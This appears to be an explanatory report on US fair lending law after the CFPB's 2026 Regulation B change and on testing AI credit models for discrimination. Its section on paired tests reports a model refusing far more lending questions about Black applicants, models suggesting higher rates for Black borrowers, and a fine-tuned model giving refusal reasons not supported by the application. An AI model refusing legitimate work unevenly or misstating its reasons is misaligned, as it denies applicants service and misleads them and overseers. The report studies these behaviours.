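The test never required equal refusal rates. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could keep the minimum if income predicted repayment at that level of credit.

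### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a new rule that deleted the sentence in Regulation B about the effects test. The sentence had stood largely unchanged since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Its replacement, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not provide for that test.

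The commentary, too, now allows practices that are neutral on their face, except where neutral criteria serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. An input that is a perfect proxy for race can therefore be lawful under the commentary if the lender did not intend to advantage or disadvantage people because of race. The CFPB also removed a warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could fail the effects test.

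Opponents told the CFPB that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency replied briefly that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, and that liability for impact may burden the developers and users of AI models that could expand access to credit. It added that if neutral policies with unequal effects now fall outside the Act, that is "a choice of Congress". It gave no example of a model that would be unlawful.

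The CFPB also turned down several requests for clarity. Lenders asked it to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and it answered that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Others asked it to state that statistical gaps alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and it left that question to the courts.

Under another part of the rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit program, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Previously, a bank whose model refused many Black applicants could have made up for this by setting up such a program for them, if it met certain conditions. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.

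Other agencies have moved the same way. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

### The dispute over the statute

The CFPB reviewed the effects test in line with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". But an executive order cannot change a statute, so the agency's case depends on what ECOA means.

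ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic. The CFPB argues that these words concern the lender's reasons, not the results. It relies on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court held that a law covers disparate impact when its wording refers to the results of an action as well as the motive. The Fair Housing Act has such wording, since it forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. ECOA has no similar phrase. In a 2005 case on age discrimination at work, the Court likewise held that, of two neighboring provisions, only the one that mentions effects covers disparate impact.

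Another part of the Fair Housing Act weakens this argument. The section on home lending forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" in housing transactions because of race. It doesn't mention effects, and its wording is very close to ECOA's, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 decision that it also covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court explained itself only briefly and that a neighboring provision supports the Court's reading. That provision exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one that allows scoring systems to consider age, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, so they would have a purpose even if ECOA covered only intentional discrimination.

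Opponents see a similar hint in ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. That seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the words may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless violations.

The history of the Act favors the opponents more clearly. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers this insufficient without support in the statute's text. Some of the CFPB's supporters added that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban, but that point is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976 and did not add race to the ban until then.

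Court decisions give either side less support than their number suggests. In 1982 the federal appeals court for the western states held that American Express could violate ECOA without intending to discriminate when it cancelled a widow's card after her husband died. Another appeals court agreed with that reading in 1987, but the Supreme Court set its decision aside on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the point, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it does.

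The CFPB also argues on policy grounds that lenders who fear liability for unequal results may start to consider race when they design their policies. That could itself be discrimination, and it might violate the Constitution when the law compels it. Commenters objected that the CFPB's proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. They also pointed out that credit is unlike university admissions, because a bank that approves one more applicant does not have to refuse another.

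The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledges that most opposed the proposal. Industry groups were prominent among the supporters. The Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights law group, argued that the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning an interpretation that administrations of both parties had held. The number of opposing comments does not determine whether a rule is lawful, but a court has a reason to strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

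### Two lawsuits

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal court in Massachusetts. The Urban League is a civil rights organization, and the association's members finance housing and small businesses in poorer areas. They ask the court to stop all three changes, which end the effects test, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and limit special credit programs. LDF and the National Consumer Law Center represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). By early December there were no reports of a ruling.

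It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others had already sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they accuse the CFPB of contradicting fifty years of consistent authority. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, so they also have a business interest in the case.

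The Washington plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the two sides are due to exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The CFPB's new rule does not bind judges, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. A refused applicant can still sue under ECOA and argue that the Act covers disparate impact. But the Act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A bank that relies on the new wording today therefore has a good chance of avoiding damages for the period before any such ruling.

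### What remains for home loans

The 2015 decision means that the Fair Housing Act still reaches disparate impact. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own regulation on how the test works, with a history of reversals:

| Year | What happened to HUD's rule |
|---|---|
| 2013 | HUD adopted a three-step test |
| 2020 | HUD replaced it with a version harder for plaintiffs to use, and a federal court quickly blocked the new version |
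| 2023 | HUD reinstated the 2013 test |
| January 2026 | HUD proposed to remove the rule and leave the test to the courts |

The title of Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) is misleading because the January document was only a proposal. HUD (2026) still called it a proposal in a notice published on 10 August. That notice would also remove disparate impact provisions from HUD's separate rules for organizations that receive its funding.

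If HUD does drop its rule, home-loan applicants will still be able to bring impact claims, because the Supreme Court reads the Act itself to allow them. But they will lose a settled order of proof. Under HUD's rule, the applicant shows the unequal effect, the lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate interest, and the applicant then has to show that a less discriminatory practice would serve it too. Without the rule, each court would have to work out from earlier cases who must prove what.

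The Supreme Court also limited these claims in 2015, ruling that a statistical gap between groups is not enough and that the person suing must identify a policy that caused it. Identifying the policy may be easier with a model than with a hundred loan officers, because if the bank's software makes every decision, the policy is the model and its cut-off.

One model can therefore be lawful for some of the bank's loans and unlawful for others. Suppose the bank uses the same fine-tuned model for all personal loans up to $12,000. A Black applicant who wants to replace her roof can challenge the gap between 30% and 45% under the Fair Housing Act. If she wants the same amount for a car, she has to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children but not age, marital status or public assistance, so a model that refuses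 too many older people would not violate it on that ground, even for roof loans.

State laws may fill part of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

### When nobody meant the model to use race

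Suppose the bank's software includes the applicant's name and address in the text it gives the model. Nobody at the bank wants the model to consider race. But the model was trained on text in which names and neighborhoods correlate with race and sex, and fine-tuning rewarded it for using anything that predicted default. If the bank had charged many of its Black borrowers higher rates in the past, and more of them had defaulted as a result, the model could learn to estimate a higher risk of default for applicants whose names are common among Black Americans.

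The model gives an applicant called Connor 12%, below the 13% cut-off, and the bank approves him. When the bank changes only the name on his file, to DeShawn, the model returns 14%, which would mean a refusal.

This looks like disparate treatment, since the name alone changed the decision. If a loan officer had marked DeShawn down for his name, that would have been discrimination, and the bank would be responsible even if its own policy forbade it. DeShawn could also cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about gay and transgender employees. The Supreme Court held that an employer discriminates because of sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision, whatever its other motives.

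The bank has a strong reply under the new commentary. A name is neutral on its face, and nobody designed the template or applied the model intending to disadvantage Black applicants. Unlike the employers in *Bostock*, the bank did not know which trait it was acting on. Disparate treatment depends on a decision-maker's reasons, and when a model replaces the loan officer, there may be no person who had reasons for the decision.

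On the CFPB's reading, the effect of the name is most likely disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer prohibits. DeShawn would therefore have no federal remedy for a car loan unless a court disagrees with the CFPB, but he could bring a disparate impact claim for a home loan. The bank would have trouble at the second step of the disparate impact test, where it would have to explain what legitimate need the applicant's first name serves.

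Free text, such as an applicant's comment that she was recently widowed, can change the answer because it puts a protected characteristic in the file. The CFPB explains in its new rule that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. The commentary on scoring systems also still bars using any protected characteristic except age as a variable. A bank that passed the applicant's comments to its model could argue that the model ignored the remark, but it would struggle to argue that the remark was neutral.

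| How the characteristic affects the score | Personal loan, under Regulation B | Home loan, under the Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| The bank uses race or sex as an input | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The bank picks a neutral input in order to exclude a group | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| An applicant's own words reveal her sex and the model counts it against her | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
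| The model infers race from a name, and nobody intended it | Probably lawful | Unlawful unless the bank can justify it |
| Ordinary facts such as income produce unequal refusal rates | Lawful | Unlawful if the facts serve no business need, or a less harmful model would do as well |

### Who could prove it

DeShawn would probably never find out. The bank's letter would have to mention his name only if it were a principal reason for the decision, and a two-point effect is unlikely to rank that high. The bank's attribution method would also miss the effect unless the bank varied his name along with the other facts.

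Civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to banks and landlords to see who gets better treatment. This works less well for a model that reads credit reports, because each tester needs a real credit file. The Lawyers' Committee (2025), a civil rights group that opposed the rule, warned the CFPB that new technology could make it harder for people to notice discrimination or prove it.

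A lawsuit would give DeShawn's lawyers the right to demand the bank's documents, but only if his complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and an ordinary refusal letter gives him few facts to put in it. Home-loan applicants have better evidence as well as a more helpful statute. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report their decisions by race and sex, and the government publishes the data, while personal loans usually have no such records.

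If the case got that far, the model would be better evidence than a loan officer's memory. An expert could run it on thousands of old applications, replace only the names, and count how many decisions changed. The expert would need the parameters the bank was using at the time, which Regulation B does not clearly require the bank to keep. Even if many decisions changed, that would show only that names affected the model's output. To prove that the bank intended this, the lawyers would need emails, design documents or testimony about why the names were in the template.

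The bank can test whether applicants' names change its model's decisions more easily than anyone else can, but the findings could be used against it. If names do change decisions and the bank leaves them in, a plaintiff can argue that it is now using a proxy on purpose. That argument might fail, because in a 1979 constitutional case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A bank that kept the names because they made the model slightly more accurate would say that it acted in spite of the effect. A jury might still doubt that explanation, since the names would be easy to delete.

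ECOA makes some of a lender's tests of its own compliance confidential if the lender corrects any problems it finds. This protection covers tests that produce new information but not reviews of existing loan files, and it is unclear whether it would cover a test that swaps the names on old applications.

Correcting the model also carries a legal risk, because the new commentary forbids proxies intended to advantage or harm a group. A bank that deletes names and addresses should be safe, since it removes the information for everyone. If it also retrained the model to approve more Black applicants, a refused white applicant could claim that the bank had chosen the model's inputs for their racial effect. The bank could answer that the same formula applies to everyone and that it did not use race to score anyone. The CFPB's rule does not settle this dispute.

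## How are credit models tested for discrimination, and what have the tests found?

A lender can test a credit model for discrimination in two main ways. In a paired test, it runs the same application twice, changing only a signal of race or sex, such as the first name, and checks whether the answer changes. It can also compare the model's approval rates across groups. The two tests can give different results. A scorecard that never receives a name passes any test that swaps names, but it may still refuse many more Black applicants than white ones because of differences in income and credit records.

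### Comparing approval rates

Suppose a model approves 3,600 of 6,000 white applicants (60%) and 1,800 of 4,000 Black applicants (45%). Lenders divide the lower rate by the higher to get the adverse impact ratio, here 0.75. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employment decisions that a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, but lending law has no such threshold. With this many applicants, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two points, so it does not explain the 15-point gap.

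The ratio of two groups' approval rates can look reassuring when a lender approves most people. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites government data for 2023 in which lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans. If everyone else counts as approved, the approval rate for Black applicants was 0.89 times the rate for white applicants, although lenders refused Black applicants almost three times as often.

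Measuring a gap also does not establish its cause. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage data and found that risk factors such as credit scores explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), likewise distinguishes disparity from discrimination, because identifying discrimination requires a judgment about the context.

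Comparing only applicants with similar finances works better for testing loan officers than for testing models. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model does not take race as an input, a comparison that adjusts for all the inputs it does take will always show that race had no effect, even if the model's risk estimates are wrong for one group.

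### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders outside mortgages rarely have data on their applicants' race, so most estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the applicant's surname and address.

Suppose half of the Americans who share a loan applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Her neighborhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents but one in 40,000 of its white residents. Her surname alone gives even odds that she is Black, and her neighborhood multiplies those odds by four, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 80%. When the lender calculates approval rates by race, it can count her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

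The estimates contain systematic errors. A Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly white suburb counts mostly as white. If the model approves such people more often than other Black applicants, the measured approval gap may be wider than the real one.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of how lenders use these methods. It draws on interviews with 35 people, including lenders' engineers and lawyers, software vendors and regulators. It found that lenders became comfortable with BISG after the CFPB described it in a white paper, and that its acceptance gives them a reason not to collect actual demographic data. Lenders have no comparable method for most other protected characteristics. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators were satisfied with that.

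The $4 billion bank could apply BISG to its 60,000 past borrowers, as long as it kept the names and addresses out of the text it gives the model. But it approved all of those people, so it would also need its records of refused applicants to compare approval rates.

### What paired tests of language models have found

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran one of the first paired tests of language models in lending. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (three levels). In the August 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap grew to about 13 percentage points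 for applicants with low credit scores.

In a further test, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also answered almost every question about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, often responding instead that lending decisions should not depend on race. Refusals learned in training can therefore create another disparity, for example if a lender's software sends unanswered cases to a slow manual queue.

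No sensible lender would state an applicant's race in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues signaled race indirectly instead, the gaps were much smaller. Applicants with typically Black names were recommended for approval 1.3 percentage points less often, and their recommended interest rates were 0.10 percentage points higher. In a separate sample of approved loans with real credit scores and no racial information, GPT-4 Turbo still suggested higher rates for Black borrowers, but the difference largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for credit scores and other risk factors.

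Bowen and colleagues tested these 2023 and 2024 models without fine-tuning them. Their results apply to models a lender might start with and don't show how a model behaves after a lender trains it on its own loans.

**One model gave fair answers but still encoded race.** Some newer models do not react to names in this way. Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, gave Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name (*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, 2026). It approved 27.27% of the applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. In 12 pairs it approved only the white-named applicant, and in 10 only the Black-named one. Models from Meta and Alibaba also showed no gap.

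But Tripathy and Buckmann found a difference inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each representing the text as a long list of numbers. They measured the average difference between these numbers for Black-named and white-named applicants, which grew through most of the 48 layers and almost vanished in the last. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's calculations for 32 white-named applicants whom it had approved. Doing this in some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names typical of the same race had much less effect.

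To get this result in those layers, the researchers multiplied the difference by as much as 40, which would not happen with a real application. The experiment shows that Gemma still holds information about race that can affect its decisions, but it is not evidence that the model would discriminate in normal use.

Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate with a small amount of fine-tuning. They did not test ordinary fine-tuning on repayment records, so a bank should repeat the name test on its own model after training rather than rely on a good result for the downloaded version.

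Agarwal and colleagues tested whether an applicant's neighborhood affects a model's decision. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each one, changing only the neighborhood's relative income and share of minority residents to match those of a nearby, mostly white neighborhood with a similar income. They ran both versions through four open-weight models, sometimes with an added instruction against bias. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused the version from the minority neighborhood, averaged across five states and three groups.

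| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies.

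Instructions against bias did not work reliably in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, but in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. The results may differ partly because Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, and instructions can have less effect without it.

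The prompts also differed from a lender's because they stated the share of minority residents as a number and contained no credit score, which left the models with little other information. These gaps would probably differ in size at a bank that leaves neighborhood data out.

Llama-Open-Finance is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developer fine-tuned for finance. In the table, its gap in refusals is 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for Llama 3.1, but the reasons it gave were more skewed. Among applications for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it cited insufficient cash for 35.3% of the originals and 18.0% of the copies. Llama 3.1 showed no such gap. The fine-tuned model also cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in some states, although the applications contained no credit history. A bank that copied these reasons into its letters would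 give applicants false explanations.

Comparing refusal rates alone can miss such problems. Mistral refused the two versions almost equally often, but among the New York applications from Hispanic neighborhoods, it gave "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies.

Azime and colleagues compared ten open-weight models, including finance models, on loans from Ghana, Germany and the United States. FinMA-7B-full, a model fine-tuned for finance, had the widest gap between men's and women's approval rates on the German data, at 13 percentage points. Its gap was 3 points on the Ghanaian data and zero on the American data.

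These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning widens disparities. The German test set held only about 200 applications, and even random guessing produced a gap of 15 points. The ten models did not include the one that FinMA's developers fine-tuned, so the results do not compare FinMA before and after fine-tuning. A gap of zero does not necessarily indicate fairness either, because the models often gave every applicant the same answer.

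Developers trained the finance models in both studies on general financial text and tasks, not on one lender's loans. The hypothetical bank would train its model on 60,000 loans with known outcomes. This might narrow a gap between groups if real repayment records outweighed stereotypes from the model's original training text, or widen it if the model learned from those records to associate certain names or neighborhoods with default. None of these experiments shows which effect would be larger.

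### What tests of lenders' own models have found

Evidence on models that lenders train from scratch is closer to actual practice. Coots and colleagues obtained data from a large US online lending platform that uses an automated model to approve and price loans. Their main sample was 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, with borrowers' race and sex estimated from names and addresses.

One test for discrimination compares a lender's profits on loans to different groups. If the lender prices risk accurately, it should earn about the same return on each group. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charged its members too much for the risk they posed. This test avoids a problem with comparing default rates, which can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, because one group may have more people close to the cut-off.

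The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The researchers concluded that Black borrowers and men had received relatively cheap loans. The platform withheld its risk score, so they looked for the cause by training their own model on the same inputs. That model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

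A lender that looked only at approval rates could therefore miss this bias or get its direction wrong. The profit test covers only people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the model wrongly refused others. The results also come from one platform, and another lender's model might make different errors. But the method would work for any lender with enough repaid loans, including one that fine-tunes a language model.

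Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several kinds of model on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, without using sensitive characteristics as inputs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

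Alcarva then changed how the models learned. One method, reweighing, makes some past loans count more than others in training. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, of which 6,000 went to white borrowers, with 360 defaults, and 4,000 went to Black borrowers, with 440 defaults. The overall default rate is 8%, so if race and default were unrelated, 480 white borrowers and 320 Black borrowers would have defaulted. Reweighing therefore counts each white borrower's default as 1.33 defaults (480/360) and each Black borrower's default as 0.73 (320/440). It adjusts repaid loans in the same way. The model is then less likely to treat traits that are more common among Black borrowers as signs of risk.

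Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing adds a second model that predicts the applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the prediction is right. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765.

These results are directly relevant to self-trained models, because Alcarva built the kinds that lenders use. However, they come from one lender, and US law does not define the group studied. Alcarva did not fine-tune a language model, and there seems to be no published test of whether reweighing works as well for a fine-tuned one.

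### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose the earlier model, which approved 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, has an AUC of 0.780. The lender then trains another version that approves 58% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The ratio of Black to white approval rates rises from 0.75 to 0.84, while the AUC falls to 0.775, which means the model correctly ranks five fewer of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer.

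The alternative approves 120 fewer white applicants and 160 more Black applicants. It may also approve a few more people who default. If the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 6.0% to 6.2%, and the lender earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, its profit on these applicants falls from about $2.62 million to $2.57 million, or 2%.

There is no agreement on whether that loss is acceptable. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several standards that lenders use in practice. Some lenders accept a loss of one to two percentage points on their chosen measure. Others accept an alternative model if its accuracy is within the original model's margin of error, or if it still beats the lender's previous model. The example would meet the one-to-two-point standard.

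Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a much stricter attitude toward losing accuracy. Some lenders accepted no loss, and one interviewee complained of modelers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's accuracy fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. Business executives usually made the final decision and could overrule the fair lending team.

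A lender may defend a model on cost as well as accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a lender that builds a model on its own data to avoid paying for credit reports. The model relies heavily on ZIP codes, and a model based on credit scores would discriminate less. The lender could argue that the savings are a legitimate business need, but that argument is weaker if the two models cost about the same.

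Lenders usually search for a less discriminatory model through "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, check the gap between groups, and repeat for each input. Several interviewees considered this method outdated for complex models, because other inputs can often supply the same information as the removed one. A few lenders instead train thousands of versions with different settings and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% to 2% of the best.

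Searching for a less discriminatory version is harder with a language model. The bank can easily drop a fact from its template, but it has to fine-tune the model again for each version, so testing thousands might be too expensive. A large search can also make a version look better than it is. If the bank tests 1,000 versions on the same 2,000 applicants, the smallest gap it finds is probably partly due to chance, so the bank should check that version on applicants it has not yet used. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses the related question of when a lender has searched enough to stop.

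A dispute over accuracy ended the best-known outside review of a lender's own model. Upstart, an online lending platform, used education and employment data in its model. In 2020 it agreed with the Legal Defense Fund (LDF) and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants less often and identified an alternative with a smaller gap. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to narrow the gap.

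### Is the adjustment itself discrimination?

Every method of reducing a racial gap uses information about race at some stage. Lenders' lawyers worry that this is disparate treatment, and the risk depends largely on the stage at which the information is used.

| How the lender uses race | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| To score each applicant | Race is an input to the model | Unlawful |
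| To train the model | Reweighing or adversarial debiasing | Disputed, and many lenders avoid it |
| To choose between finished models | Picking the version with the smallest gap | Disputed, but some lenders' lawyers approve it |
| To decide which inputs to drop | Drop-one analysis | Common practice, though not free of risk |

Coots and colleagues show how the ban in the first row can leave a model less accurate. Adding race and sex to the platform's model would correct its errors, but they conclude that this would break fair lending law. The correction would make the model more accurate for each group, but it would also raise the price of loans to Black borrowers.

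The argument for the other three methods is that the finished model does not use applicants' race, that the lender has to choose some version of the model, and that no applicant has a right to the version that favors them. Black and colleagues reject the common view among lenders that disparate treatment law forbids any use of protected characteristics in developing a model.

The objection is that the lender chose the model for its racial effect. In the example, 120 fewer white applicants get loans, and those denied because of that choice could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after too few Black candidates did well. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

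A lender can try to distinguish *Ricci* by arguing that it changed its model before anyone applied, whereas the firefighters had already taken the exam. That argument seems good for a model still in development, but weaker if the lender replaces a model after seeing whom it refused.

The CFPB's 2026 rule makes the defense harder to use for personal loans. If ECOA does not cover disparate impact, a lender cannot easily say that it changed its model to avoid disparate-impact liability. It can still say so for home loans, where that liability remains. A bank that uses one model for both personal and home loans would have a better reason to adjust it than a bank that makes only car loans.

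Because they fear disparate treatment claims, many lenders keep data on race from the people who build their models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer described builders who were told only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Another lender lets its builders run an automatic bias check but limits how often, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work out applicants' race.

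Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from a smaller lender. A community bank may not have enough staff for two separate teams, and if the same people fine-tune the model, estimate borrowers' race and choose the final version, the bank will find it harder to show that race played no part in the design.

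## What proof that a model works do regulators demand?

Neither ECOA nor the FCRA sets a minimum accuracy for a lender's own credit model. Regulation B contains a binding statistical test, but a lender has to pass it only if its model uses applicants' ages. Federal regulators also give banks detailed supervisory guidance on checking their models. Their April 2026 rewrite of that guidance excludes generative AI, so it probably does not cover the $4 billion bank's fine-tuned language model.

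### The statistical test in Regulation B

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants' creditworthiness mechanically. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound," such a system must meet four conditions, which concern its data, purpose, statistical methods and revalidation.

The bank's 60,000 past loans look like the right kind of data, since 4,800 of the borrowers defaulted and the others did not. The regulation requires data from people who applied within a reasonable period, but it does not define that period. If the bank counts defaults over 18 months, even its newest usable loans are 18 months old. A bank that went back 15 years to find enough defaults would have more trouble defending its data. The condition also refers to applicants, but the bank's records leave out everyone it refused. Scorecards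 have always had the same gap, so a regulator could hardly reject a language model because of it.

The general text that Alibaba used to train Qwen is a newer problem, because that text did not compare good and bad borrowers. The bank can answer that the model learned to read a file from the general text and learned what predicts default from the loan records. That answer is convincing if the file contains only card balances, late payments and time in job, because the bank has thousands of examples of each. It is weaker if the template includes job titles. Suppose 60 of the 60,000 borrowers were bartenders and five of them defaulted. The model can learn very little from five defaults, so its estimate for the next bartender may depend mostly on what it learned about bartenders from the general text.

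The condition about purpose is easier to meet. Alibaba built Qwen for general use, but the bank uses its own copy, which it trained to predict default.

To validate the model, the bank could set aside 12,000 loans, 960 of which defaulted. If the model's AUC on them is 0.72, the margin of error is about 0.02 in either direction. That is precise enough to show that the model is better than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, but not that it is better than a scorecard with an AUC of 0.71. To show that, the bank would have to run both on the same loans and compare them with a paired test.

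Regulation B sets no timetable for revalidation. The official commentary, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), suggests comparing late payments across bands of scores, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those on whom the lender validated the system. Suppose the bank looks back at 7,000 loans that the model approved:

| Predicted default | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
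|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 3,000 | 60 | 66 | 2.2% |
| 4% to 8% | 2,500 | 150 | 185 | 7.4% |
| 8% to 13% | 1,500 | 150 | 225 | 15% |

The default rate rises from band to band, so the model still ranks borrowers correctly, and its AUC might barely have changed. But the riskiest borrowers it approved, those in the 8% to 13% band, defaulted 15% of the time, which is above the bank's 13% break-even point. The bank earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so it lost $202,500 on that band instead of earning the $315,000 it expected. The bank needs to rescale the model's probabilities or lower the cut-off.

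To compare applicants, lenders often use the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands, subtract each band's old share from its new share, multiply by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the bands. Suppose the model used to rate 50% of applicants under 8%, 30% between 8% and 13%, and 20% above the cut-off, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5), or about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 is a minor change, yet the bank now refuses 30% of its applicants instead of 20%. The index is useful for detecting large shifts, but a bank should also watch its refusal rate.

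Frequent retraining makes revalidation harder. If the bank retrains its language model every three months, it will have done so six times by the time the first loans approved by any one version are 18 months old. The bank can run each new version on older loans and watch for early signs of trouble, such as payments 60 days late within the first six months.

### Models that come from someone else

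A new lender has no past loans, so it may start with a scoring system built on other lenders' records. It must validate that system once it has enough borrowers of its own, but Regulation B does not define "enough". A lender with 500 finished loans and 40 defaults might measure an AUC of 0.72, but with so few defaults the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 (a weak model) to 0.81 (a good one). A regulator could reasonably let such a lender wait for more data.

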